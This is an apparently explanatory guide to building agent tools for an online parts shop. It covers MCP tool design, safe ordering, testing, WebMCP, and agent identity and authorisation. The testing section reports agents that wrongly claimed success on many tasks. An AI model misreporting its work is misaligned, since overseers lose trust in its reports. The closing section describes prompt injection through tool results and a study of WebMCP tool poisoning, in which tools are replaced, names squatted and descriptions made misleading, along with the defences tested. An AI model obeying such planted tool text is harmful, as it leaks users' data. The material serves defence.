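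The agent's framework mattered as much as its tools. GPT-5 succeeded on 52.9% of tasks in WALT without any tools, compared with 49.9% in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of APIs. On the shopping tasks alone, it succeeded on 43.2% in WALT and 33.2% in Hybrid-Agent. WALT did better partly because it gives the model screenshots, which Hybrid-Agent doesn't. Adding screenshots to Hybrid-Agent on the shop's administration pages raised its success without tools from 39.6% to 46.7%, a little over half the way to WALT's 52.2%. Owners can't choose the framework a customer's agent uses, so they should test their tools with more than one.

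Tools increased token use in all three frameworks, and only WALT's small set reduced the number of steps. With Hybrid-Agent's 437 tools per site, agents spent extra steps finding and inspecting the right one. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were too specific to be useful, and agents never called a large share of them. Lou and colleagues recommend tools that each perform a fixed, reusable operation and work well together, leaving decisions that depend on the current page to the agent. By that standard, `find_and_order_cheapest_seal` is a poor tool because it decides which part to order, whereas `find_part` leaves that choice to the agent.

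They also rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither, but GPT-5-nano did not. A page that clearly explains how to order may therefore be a useful first step for a shop whose visitors use strong models.

### Names, descriptions and inputs

A model chooses a tool mainly by its name and description, and many descriptions are poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that 73% of the MCP tools it examined had repeated names, and thousands had descriptions that explained an input wrongly or left out what the tool returns. It then tested which deliberately introduced faults affected the model's choice. Faults in explaining what a tool does had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

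Anthropic suggests writing a tool's description as if for a new colleague, including anything an experienced employee would take for granted. At the parts shop, that includes explaining that P-1042 and P-1042B are different sizes. Input names should also be specific, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. A better description can also correct an agent's odd habits. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to searches, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

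Adding an example of a call seems to help. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 correctly used a tool with an example in 47.3% of cases and the same tool without one in 41.9%. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 46.7% and 29.3%. But the models were choosing between the two versions, so these results reflect which tool they prefer and don't show that an example prevents mistakes when the shop has only one ordering tool.

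The input schema can prevent some mistakes by itself. It can limit the delivery method to a fixed list, require a whole number for the quantity, and reject unknown fields, so that a misspelt `delivry_note` causes an error instead of being ignored. It should also include every field that real orders use.

### Results and error messages

Tool results take up space in the model's input, so they should contain little beyond what the agent needs next. In an example from Anthropic, a detailed result from the workplace chat service Slack takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. The concise version leaves out identifiers, and the agent can request the detailed one when a later call needs them. If a search for "seal" matches 300 parts, `find_part` could return the best ten, the total number of matches, and a suggestion to add the appliance's model number.

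Anthropic also found that Claude makes fewer mistakes with readable names than with long random identifiers. But a basket that doesn't require a login needs a random identifier, because anyone who guesses the identifier can open the basket. The shop can return the part's name beside the identifier. Even short results should keep the price, currency and time, which the log will need.

MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error covers problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request. A tool execution error, marked `isError: true`, covers problems the model may be able to fix, such as a date in the past. The specification recommends that clients show execution errors to the model, but lets them choose whether to show it protocol errors. If a shop reports "out of stock" as a protocol error, the model may never see it.

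### Placing an order safely

Suppose the shop's server stores an order and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the order went through. If it tries again, the customer may get two seals, and if it gives up, it may report a failure when a seal is already on its way.

An idempotency key solves this problem by identifying one intended action, which the server carries out only once, however often the request arrives. The server saves the key and the order in the same database transaction. If a second request arrives with the same key and the same basket, the server returns the original result. If the basket is different, it returns an error.

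MCP's tool specification doesn't define such a key, so the shop has to add it as an ordinary input. MCP's own request number won't work, because a client must use a new number when it repeats a call with the customer's answer. The shop should also create the key itself. A model that generates its own keys might use a new one for the retry, and the server would then place a second order.

A preview step is a good place to create the key. A new tool, `preview_order`, calculates the full price and the delivery date without placing the order. The customer can see that a seal priced at 38 euros will cost 42.90 with delivery. The server can also require confirmation through `input_required` when the agent places the order. Supabase, a database company quoted in Model Context Protocol's release announcement, wants to use the same mechanism to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete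 data.

The basket could still change between the preview and the purchase. If the customer uses a phone to add a filter to it, the agent will order something it hasn't previewed. To prevent this, the server gives the basket a version number and raises it with every change. If the preview returns version 3 and the customer's change makes it version 4, the server rejects an order for version 3.

Some mistakes will still get through, so the shop also needs a `cancel_order` tool and a clear deadline for using it. It is simple to cancel an order before the parcel is packed. After that, the customer needs a return, which takes longer and may cost money. The order result should include the deadline so that the agent can pass it on to the customer.

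### The parts shop's order tool

The definition below includes the idempotency key as `order_key`, and the delivery note that the earlier version lacked:

```json
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "description": "Places a binding order for one basket and charges the customer's saved payment method. Call preview_order first and copy basket_version, total_eur and order_key from its result. If you get no reply, repeat the call with the same order_key. The shop will place the order only once.",
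  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "basket_id": { "type": "string" },
      "basket_version": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "total_eur": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Total from the preview, such as 42.90"
      },
      "order_key": { "type": "string" },
      "delivery_note": {
        "type": "string",
        "maxLength": 200,
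        "description": "Optional message for the driver"
      }
    },
    "required": ["basket_id", "basket_version", "total_eur", "order_key"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The agent has to send the total back so that the server can compare it with the current price. A successful order returns:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {
    "order_number": "EP-20418",
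    "basket_id": "bsk_70c2",
    "items": [
      {
        "sku": "P-1042",
        "name": "Pump seal",
        "quantity": 1,
        "unit_price_eur": "38.00"
      }
    ],
    "delivery_eur": "4.90",
    "total_eur": "42.90",
    "placed_at": "2026-12-05T10:14:09Z",
    "cancel_until": "2026-12-05T16:00:00Z"
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

In practice the server should also return the same data as text in a `content` field, for clients that don't read structured results. If the price has gone up since the preview, the result is an error:

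```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Order not placed and nothing charged. The price of P-1042 changed from 38.00 to 39.50 EUR after the preview. Call preview_order again for basket bsk_70c2 and show the customer the new total before ordering."
    }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

Unlike "Order failed", this message gives the next step and doesn't leave the agent to guess whether the shop charged the customer.

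### Testing the tools

The shop can test its tools on a copy of the site and database:

1. Take about 30 real requests from support emails and search logs, remove personal details, and write down the correct outcome for each. Keep the customers' wording, such as "my D60 is leaking underneath". Include some requests that should end without an order, for example because the part doesn't fit.
2. Set aside ten of the requests. Use the other 20 to improve the tools and these ten only for the final check. Anthropic used held-out tasks in this way to avoid tuning its tools to one set of questions.
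3. Run every request ten times with the tools and ten times by browsing the ordinary pages. Use the same models for both, try at least two agent frameworks, and restore the database before each run.
4. Compare the whole database before and after each run. An order for one seal should add one basket and one order and reduce the stock by one. If the customer's saved address has also changed, the run fails even if the order is correct.
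5. Cause some problems on purpose. Cut the connection just after the server saves an order, change a price after the preview, and decline a confirmation.
6. Record the time, tokens, tool calls and errors for each run, then read the failed runs.

The database comparison is needed because the agent's own report of success can be wrong. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, the agent with the reasoning model wrongly reported success on 22% of tasks, and the agent with the non-reasoning model did so on 33%.

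The test should also include some unrelated tools, since a customer's agent will probably have them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an average of 15 tools per task, about four of which were necessary. The best of 20 models passed 82.2% of the tasks. Only 36.7% of the diagnosed failures involved tool calls. In the rest, the agent made mistakes such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results. Rewriting a tool description may not fix those, so someone should read the failed runs before changing the tools.

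Repeated runs matter because a good average can hide unreliable behaviour. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets five in a row right is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

So a customer who places five orders has about a 41% chance of at least one failure. The agent needs a success rate of about 98% per order to get all five right 90% of the time.

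Real runs may not be independent, because some requests are harder than others. An agent that fails on the same three of the 30 requests every time and completes all the others also averages 90%. The parts shop should report results for each request as well as the average, because an agent that always fails on returns needs a different fix from one that occasionally fails on any request.

A small test can find serious faults but not small improvements. Even after 20 successes out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. To detect a rise in success from 85% to 90% reliably, the shop would need nearly 700 independent runs of each version. It shouldn't spend weeks choosing between two wordings on the basis of 30 requests.

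### When the page gains functions that the tools lack

Tools that work well for agents at launch can fall behind the page that people use. Suppose the shop adds parcel lockers to its checkout page in March, discount codes in May and gift receipts in September, and nobody updates the tools. Each omission is minor, but by autumn the tools and the page have lost action parity, meaning an agent can no longer do everything a customer can.

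The shop may not notice a missing function, because it doesn't cause an error on the server. An agent might go back to the page made for people, tell the customer that the shop has no lockers, or open a support ticket, as the ServiceNow agent did.

The best protection is for the human page to use the same API as the tools. A developer who adds parcel lockers to the page then has to add them to the API first, and only the tool definition can still fall behind. The shop can check that with a list of page actions and their equivalents:

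| Action on the page | Equivalent for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Add a delivery note | `delivery_note` in `place_order` | Available |
| Choose a parcel locker | None | Missing since March |
| Delete the account | None | Left out on purpose |

An automated test can compare the fields in the checkout form with this list and block a release if a new field isn't on it. The owner then has to decide whether agents should have the new function. If not, the tool's description should link to the page where customers can do it themselves.

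After the shop updates its tools, clients may keep the old tool list until its `ttlMs` runs out. If the update adds a required `locker_id` field, orders from agents with the old list will fail. New fields should therefore be optional at first, with a default that matches the old behaviour. The shop should rerun its test after every change to the checkout, and the browsing runs will also show whether the tools are still worth maintaining.

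## Offering tools from inside the web page

The tools described so far run on the shop's server, where an agent can call them at any time without opening the site. A site can also offer tools through the page a customer already has open. This makes sense when the customer has signed in and wants to watch what the agent does. Someone comparing pump seals might ask the browser's assistant to put the right one in the basket. The customer then sees the seal appear in the basket and can remove it with a click if the agent chose badly.

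The main proposal for such tools is WebMCP, a draft browser interface. Walderman, Lee and colleagues, six engineers at Microsoft and Google, published the first version in August 2025. Its tools have the same parts as MCP tools, but specification.website's *WebMCP* explains that the calls stay inside the browser instead of travelling over a network. The shop doesn't need an MCP server to use WebMCP.

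### How a page tool works

On the parts shop's product page, a call would go like this:

1. The page loads, and its JavaScript registers a tool called `add_to_basket`. The registration includes a description, an input schema and the function to run.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page has. It gets back the names, descriptions and schemas, but not the function's code.
3. The model picks the tool, and the agent gives the browser the arguments, in this case P-1042 and a quantity of 1.
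4. The browser runs the page's function in the customer's session. The function sends the shop the same request as the "Add to basket" button and updates the basket on the screen.
5. The function returns a result, and the browser passes it to the agent.

The registration takes about twenty lines. This one follows the syntax in Klepper and Beaufort's *Imperative API* (2026), Google's guide for developers, as updated in October 2026:

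```html
<script type="module">
  if (document.modelContext) {
    await document.modelContext.registerTool({
      name: "add_to_basket",
      description: "Adds a part to the basket shown on this page. Does not place an order.",
      inputSchema: {
        type: "object",
        properties: {
          sku: { type: "string", description: "Part number, such as P-1042" },
          quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 }
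        },
        required: ["sku", "quantity"]
      },
      execute: async ({ sku, quantity }) => {
        const basket = await addToBasket(sku, quantity, "agent");
        return `Added ${quantity} x ${sku} at ${basket.unitPrice} EUR each. ` +
               `Basket ${basket.id} now totals ${basket.total} EUR.`;
      }
    });
  }
</script>
```

The first `if` makes the script do nothing in a browser without WebMCP. The tool calls the same `addToBasket` function as the button, so the shop doesn't have to write its basket rules twice. The function's new third argument marks the request as coming from an agent. Without it, the shop's server would receive the same request for a tool call as for a click, and nobody could tell the two apart later.

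A developer can also attach hints to a tool. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as a search. `untrustedContentHint` warns that the result may contain text from outsiders, such as customer reviews. `consequentialHint` marks serious actions, such as placing an order. Browsers and agents can use this hint to require the customer's confirmation, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, so the shop's server still has to check for itself.

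The MCP server always has to list `place_order`, but the page can wait until checkout to register that tool and remove it afterwards. The browser then notifies the agent that the list of tools has changed.

If the page moves to a new address before a tool's function finishes, the agent receives `null` instead of a result. A tool that places an order and immediately loads the confirmation page could therefore leave the agent without an order number, and the agent might try again. Here too, the idempotency key from the server's `place_order` prevents a retry from ordering a second seal. Many shops embed payment forms from another company's site, and by default, embedded pages from other sites can't register tools. The shop has to allow it, and the payment company has to name the sites that may use its tools.

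### Page tools or server tools

| Question | Page tools | Server tools over MCP |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be open? | The page, in a browser with WebMCP | Nothing |
| How does the agent get access? | Through the customer's signed-in session | Through a separate login, if the server requires one |
| What can the agent work with? | The open page, including unsaved changes | Data on the server |
| How does the agent find the tools? | By opening the page | By connecting to the server |
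| When do the tools disappear? | When the page closes or removes them | When the owner removes them |

A repair company that reorders filters every Monday night needs server tools, because nobody has the page open. Page tools are better when the work exists only in the browser, such as a half-finished drawing on a shared whiteboard. They could also help with applications that draw everything on a canvas and so have a nearly empty accessibility tree.

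An agent can use page tools without a person watching. Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026) announced in April that agents could call these tools from the company's remote browser. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, says WebMCP is mainly meant for a browser on the user's own machine with a person involved. Running WebMCP unattended gives up most of its advantage over a server.

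A shop's buttons and its tools for agents can share the same code. In the example shop that freshman.tech's *WebMCP* builds, both call the same four functions, so the agent doesn't get a separate version of the shop.

Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* describes a shortcut for sites that already have an MCP server. Cloudflare adds one line to each page to load a script, which gets the list of tools from the MCP server and registers a copy of each one in the page. When an agent calls a copy, the script forwards the call to the server with the visitor's session and returns the result. But Rowe's example code doesn't update the page, so if an agent added a seal this way, the customer might still see an empty basket until the page reloaded. Page tools run visibly, as Chrome for Developers describes them, only if the developer makes the function update the screen.

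### A draft that keeps changing

The WebMCP interface moved from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext` during 2026, so many examples online no longer work. Tiwari's *WebMCP in 2026* reports that Chrome 150 deprecated the old form. Code that uses only the old form fails in any browser that has only the new one, but a script can check for both, as specification.website suggests.

Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, lists other breaking changes. The editors removed two methods in March and replaced a third weeks later. Agents have had to adapt too. In *Web MCP tools*, Shopify tells agent developers to send arguments as text because Chrome 153 rejects objects. Chrome is due to accept objects from version 155 and to deprecate text.

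Parts of the draft are still unwritten. An April copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* includes a method for asking the customer something while a tool runs, but its steps read "TODO: fill this out". According to Nabors, the steps were still missing in September. The April copy also has only a placeholder for the declarative version, which would turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool through a few extra attributes, though Chrome already supports a version of this feature.

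### Support in December 2026

WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the W3C, the main standards body for the web. It isn't a W3C standard or on the track to become one. WebMCP is modeled on MCP, and according to minutes published by W3C (2025), the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals, was most worried early on that MCP would not last. Anthropic has since moved MCP to a neutral foundation.

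Chrome's public trial began in June 2026 and covers versions 149 through 156. Such a trial lets a site that registers its domain use an experimental feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time. If Google neither extends the trial nor releases the feature, the tools will stop working for those visitors when the trial ends. Edge has a trial too, although Nabors and Tiwari both describe the feature there as hidden behind a setting. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave 17 November 2026 as the Edge trial's end date. An unofficial guide, also titled *WebMCP*, still listed the trial a few days after that date, so a site owner who needs Edge would need to check whether it is still running.

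Firefox and Safari don't support WebMCP. In a June discussion in W3C TAG's *Incubation*, a reviewer described Mozilla as interested and waiting to see what happens. The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, formally opposed the proposal on 11 June. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* page, which tracks browser features, concludes that broad support for the proposal's current form is very unlikely.

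Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes and endorses WebKit's main argument that if agents struggle with a page, its HTML and ARIA labels are inadequate, and that fixing those also helps people with screen readers. A longer extract in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* adds that an agent would still choose a tool by its name and description, and nobody can verify that these match what the tool does.

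The first argument is a good reason to fix the page before adding tools, but better labels can't turn a twelve-step checkout into two calls. The second argument also applies to buttons, as Merj's mislabelled "Cancel" button showed. Google's side asked WebKit whether it would accept WebMCP if it included only the form-based version, according to Osman's *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). WebKit had not answered by mid-June.

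Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* describes how three companies brought WebMCP into live products in August 2026. One of them, OpenAI, supplied ChatGPT, an agent that many people already had. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT can call page tools in the app's built-in browser, but not in Chrome. An arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT uses a tool, and the customer can click it to see which tools the page offers. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a purchase. It doesn't support tools from embedded content, so the customer has to fill in a payment form embedded from another company. At launch, the feature was unavailable in business and school workspaces.

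Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced ten tools on every shop that uses its standard theme system, with nothing for the owner to install. Agents could fill a cart and take the customer to checkout, where the customer had to complete the order. By late November there were 17 tools, including one that places the order after the customer confirms. The cart tool also has a safeguard much like the parts shop's basket version. If the customer has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current contents.

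Cloudflare's one-line script, also from August, is still a preview. Search Engine Journal points out that site owners may not be the only ones who design these interfaces. A merchant on Shopify may already offer 17 tools without having chosen any of them or written their descriptions. Running `document.modelContext.getTools()` in the browser's console lists the tools a page offers.

### VOIX, tools written in HTML

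Schultze and colleagues' VOIX, described earlier, declares its tools in HTML, whereas WebMCP mainly uses JavaScript. To call a tool, a browser extension sends an event to the tool's element, and the page's code handles the event as it would a click. If the element has a `return` attribute, the agent waits for a result before it replies. The extension also adds facts the page declares, such as the current list of tasks, to each message the user sends. WebMCP supports only tools, so a page would need a read-only tool to supply the same facts.

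Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX in a three-day hackathon with 16 developers, about one in eight of whom had no web development experience. The developers got a workshop, documentation and access to a language model. All six teams built working applications, including a drawing program, a fitness planner and a project management tool. Many teams offered tools only when they applied, such as editing tools that became available only after the user had selected an object.

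The developers gave VOIX an average usability score of 72.3 out of 100, where 68 is typical for software. Because so few developers took part and their answers varied so much, the true average could be from about 64 to 80, so VOIX may be no easier to use than typical software. The working applications are stronger evidence that developers can learn it quickly.

Deciding which tools to build was harder. A tool that copies a single click saves little time, while one that does a whole job fails as soon as a user wants something slightly different. Some teams settled for simple tools to create, edit and delete things.

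They also timed 11 tasks in three of the applications, comparing VOIX with Perplexity's Comet browser and with an agent running in BrowserGym. Four of the results were:

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blue triangle | 2.3 s | 27.2 s | 25.3 s |
| Create a week's fitness plan | 14.4 s | 229.5 s | 1,271 s |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 6.9 s |
| Copy a task to another project | 2.7 s | 61.9 s | Failed |

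VOIX finished 10 of the 11 tasks in under three seconds. Comet failed one task and BrowserGym failed two. On the tasks they completed, they took 3 to 88 times as long as VOIX.

The ratios are too uncertain to use for planning. The researchers timed each task once per system, repeating it only after a failure. VOIX ran on a large Qwen model and BrowserGym on GPT-5-mini, so part of the difference may come from the models. The applications also had tools that suited the tasks. Still, VOIX usually needed one call where a browsing agent needed several turns, so page tools were very likely faster in these tests.

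### Measurements of WebMCP itself

WebMCP has less evidence behind it than its publicity suggests. Search Engine Journal reviewed material from OpenAI and Chrome in August and found claims that it was faster and more reliable, but no comparisons. Neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published numbers for completed tasks, errors or sales. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* compares an agent that has to read more than 40 page elements with one that has three tools, but only in a demonstration with a single booking form.

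The nekuda test described earlier found WebMCP's page tools much cheaper than browsing, but it was a single run by one company. A repeat by researchers with nothing to sell, on shops they didn't build, would be much more useful to a site owner. *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's notice of its plans, says the team will collect figures on tool use and latency during its trial, and Google could publish those too.

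### Starting now or waiting

The main reason to wait is that few customers would benefit. A customer's agent has to run in one of a few browsers, and the customer has to reach the page first, because page tools don't help anyone find a shop. The tools also disappear when the page closes. The owner would have to keep up with a draft whose changes broke existing code several times in 2026. Chrome for Developers acknowledges that a site with complicated pages may need substantial code changes first.

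A site with clean page code can start offering tools with very little work. Outline's *WebMCP support* (2026) describes how Outline, a program for shared documents, automatically turns the commands in its existing menu into tools. Each tool appears under the same rules as its menu command. New commands become available to agents without extra work, so the tools don't fall behind the page. Outline leaves out deletions and other destructive actions.

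Customers can also watch the page change and correct a mistake before they pay. This is an advantage over server tools when the wrong part looks almost like the right one. But running tools in a signed-in session is risky, because text on a page can trick an agent into calling them.

Whether the parts shop should use WebMCP depends on how its code is organized. If its buttons already call functions like `addToBasket`, it could register a search tool and a basket tool and leave payment to the customer. If the basket logic is scattered across the page, the shop should tidy that up first, which would make any later interface easier to build. Nabors recommends trying WebMCP on one important task and watching its use for three to six months. The shop could count uses by the "agent" marker in its requests. It should keep all its WebMCP code in one file, so that it only has to edit one place when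 the draft changes.

A shop that has to choose between the two should build server tools first if its customers' assistants already support MCP, because those tools don't depend on a browser trial. If the Chrome trial ends without a release, the `if` at the top of the page script will skip the registration, and customers can still use the ordinary page.

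## Establishing who an agent acts for and limiting what it can do

When an agent orders through a page tool, the parts shop's server receives the customer's login cookie and, at most, a marker that an agent took part. A call to the MCP server may arrive with no account attached. Before charging anyone, the shop needs to know which software is calling, who operates it, which user it acts for, and what that user has allowed. It also needs to record this information in case of a dispute.

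Many sites first try to identify an agent by its user-agent string, a line of text in which the client names its software. The client can write anything there, and *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes these strings as "trivially spoofed". Even an honest agent may send Chrome's string so that pages display properly. The string also doesn't show who the agent's user is or what the user has allowed it to do. Network addresses are harder to fake, but an agent on rented cloud servers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company and may change.

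Better evidence exists for each question, though none of it is complete:

| Question | Evidence the shop can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling? | A signature, if the operator has a separate key for each agent | The model and version behind it |
| Who operates it? | The domain that publishes the key | Whether the company behind the domain is honest |
| For which user? | An access token from the shop's own login page | Whether that user gave this instruction |
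| With what permission? | The token's scope, a stored limit or a signed mandate | Whether the order is what the user wanted |

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests. Meunier and Major (2026) define it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator keeps a private key, which creates the signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them.

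1. The operator puts its public keys in a file on its own domain, at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each request. These include the shop's domain and the address where the operator publishes its keys. The signature also has a creation time and an expiry time.
3. The shop's server reads the operator's address from the request, fetches the key file and finds the matching key. It stores a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file every time.
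4. The server checks the signature and the times, then classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it couldn't decide, for example because the key file was unreachable.

A request for the pump seal's page might look like this, with long values shortened and line breaks added:

```http
GET /parts/P-1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: parts.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
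Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");created=1796465640;
    expires=1796465700;keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:RdNF...:
```

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from `agents.example` signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain and sign every request correctly. Signatures do let the shop recognise an agent that behaved well last month, because an impostor can't sign as that agent without its key. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file that gives an operator's identity, purpose and expected request rate, but operators would write it themselves.

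If the signature covers only the shop's domain, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the shop until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

This is more serious with MCP, because tool calls to a server normally all go to one address, with the arguments in the request body. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't protect the body unless the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of the content, and signs that too. The shop should require a signed digest for `place_order`. Otherwise someone could change the quantity and the signature would still be valid.

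The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The group intends it to become a standard, but it isn't one yet, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027. The group has missed its original milestone of finishing the specifications by the end of April 2026. Cloudflare already checks these signatures in its firewall and bot management products, so a shop that uses them may not have to write its own verification code. Most web requests still have no signature, and Meunier and Major warn against drawing conclusions from a missing one.

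### Delegation through OAuth

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out the user, partly because a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. OAuth, a long-established standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another, can identify the user and the permission. At the parts shop it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the customer to the shop's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
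2. The customer signs in there and approves or refuses the request. The agent never receives the password.
3. The shop issues a short-lived code, and the agent's software exchanges it for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each tool call. The shop checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and allows the action.

Ordinary OAuth identifies the customer and the application, but one application may run many agents. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose two additions. In the first step, `requested_actor` identifies the agent, so the customer can see its name on the consent screen. In the third, the agent proves its own identity with an `actor_token`. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, explains that the final token identifies the user, the application and the agent. Decoded, it might contain:

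```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.parts.example",
  "sub": "customer-5521",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example/shopping" },
  "aud": "https://parts.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796467440
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the customer, and the one inside `act` identifies the agent. The `aud` field restricts the token to the shop's MCP server, and `exp` makes it expire after half an hour. A scope like `orders:create` is only a label, so the shop has to store any spending limit with the customer's account and check it at every order.

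OAuth and the `act` field are already standardized, but the additions for agents are still proposals. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026, and the OAuth working group had not adopted it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user, and proposes a common format. That draft was due to expire on 1 November. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) proposed combining evidence of the user's consent with delegation through a chain of agents.

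A shop doesn't have to wait for any of them. It can use ordinary OAuth now and record the agent in the `act` field when the agent's software supports it. Even that would be more than many MCP servers do. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP's OAuth-based authorisation as optional and inconsistently adopted.

### Signed purchase mandates

An access token shows that the customer let an agent place orders, but not that the customer agreed to this seal at this price. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, adds signed records called mandates. Its first public version has three kinds of mandate.

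A cart mandate is for a customer who is present at the time of purchase. The shop signs a basket that lists the items, the total and the refund terms. The customer's device displays the basket and adds its own signature after the customer approves it, for example with a fingerprint. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the signatures no longer match the basket.

A customer who will be away when the agent makes a purchase signs an intent mandate in advance. It sets conditions, such as one P-1042 seal for at most 50 euros before Friday. It also includes the agent's restatement of the request, so the customer can catch a misunderstanding before signing. The third kind, a payment mandate, shows the payment network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

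The shop keeps the signed basket or the signed conditions with its payment record. If the customer complains that the seal cost 45 euros, the signed total of 42.90 settles the dispute. If the customer denies ordering anything, the signature shows that the customer's device approved the basket, though not who was holding the device. If the seal doesn't fit, the mandate is little help, because it contains the part number but not the advice that led the customer to choose it. Intent mandates leave more room for dispute, because the shop can prove that an order stayed under 50 euros, but "a seal that fits my dishwasher" still needs interpretation.

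Google announced the protocol with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, but that doesn't show how many shops can accept a mandate or how many customers have an agent that can produce one. The parts shop should ask its payment provider before building anything. Meanwhile, the shop can keep the basket version, the total the agent sent back and the customer's confirmation. This record is weaker evidence than a mandate because the shop writes it itself, but it covers the same facts.

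### How text can redirect an authorised agent

These checks don't help if a genuine agent with a valid token does something its customer never wanted. A language model receives the customer's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from information. Prompt injection can therefore come through tools as well as pages, such as when `find_part` returns a customer review with a sentence addressed to AI agents.

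Tool descriptions are particularly risky because the model is supposed to follow their guidance on using a tool. An agent connected to the parts shop and nine other servers receives descriptions from all ten, and a misleading description from any one of them can influence how the agent uses the other servers' tools. The shop can at least return reviews only on request and in a field marked as untrusted, although the label doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore what is inside.

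In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied tampering with the tools that a web page offers to agents. They assumed that the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising script. The attacker wants the agent to call a malicious tool, hand over private data or change how it carries out the task without the user noticing. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted four tasks: searching for articles, sending a sales report, checking out at a shop and updating a driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

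| Kind of tampering | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a genuine tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Taking a genuine tool's name before it registers | 100% | 17% |
| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Hiding the misleading text in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combining tampering with the tool list and a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

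Misleading descriptions worked less often than replaced tools, but a user would find them harder to notice because the report or order usually still goes through. Replaced tools usually broke the task, although Lee and colleagues attribute this to how they built the attack and expect that a careful attacker could avoid breaking the task.

The choice of model made a large difference to attacks that used tool descriptions, but almost none to attacks that replaced the tool. With the very long description, Claude never called the malicious tool in 40 runs, while the attack succeeded on Gemini 72% of the time. When the tool was replaced, the model received only the false tool and had nothing to compare it with, and the newer models did hardly better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

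Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the "read-only" hint alone is an effective way to manipulate an agent needs more evidence. They base it on a test in which agents called a tool with that hint and a neutral description in 87% of runs. In another of their tests, with a different tool name and four tasks, a hint-based attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The hint's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the tool's name and the task.

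The researchers also tested two defences. The software rejected a second tool with the same name from a different source, to prevent tools from being replaced. It also restricted what data a tool from an outside source could receive, to protect against misleading descriptions. Each defence cut successful attacks of its type to zero. The agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker, so the protection came from limits outside the model.

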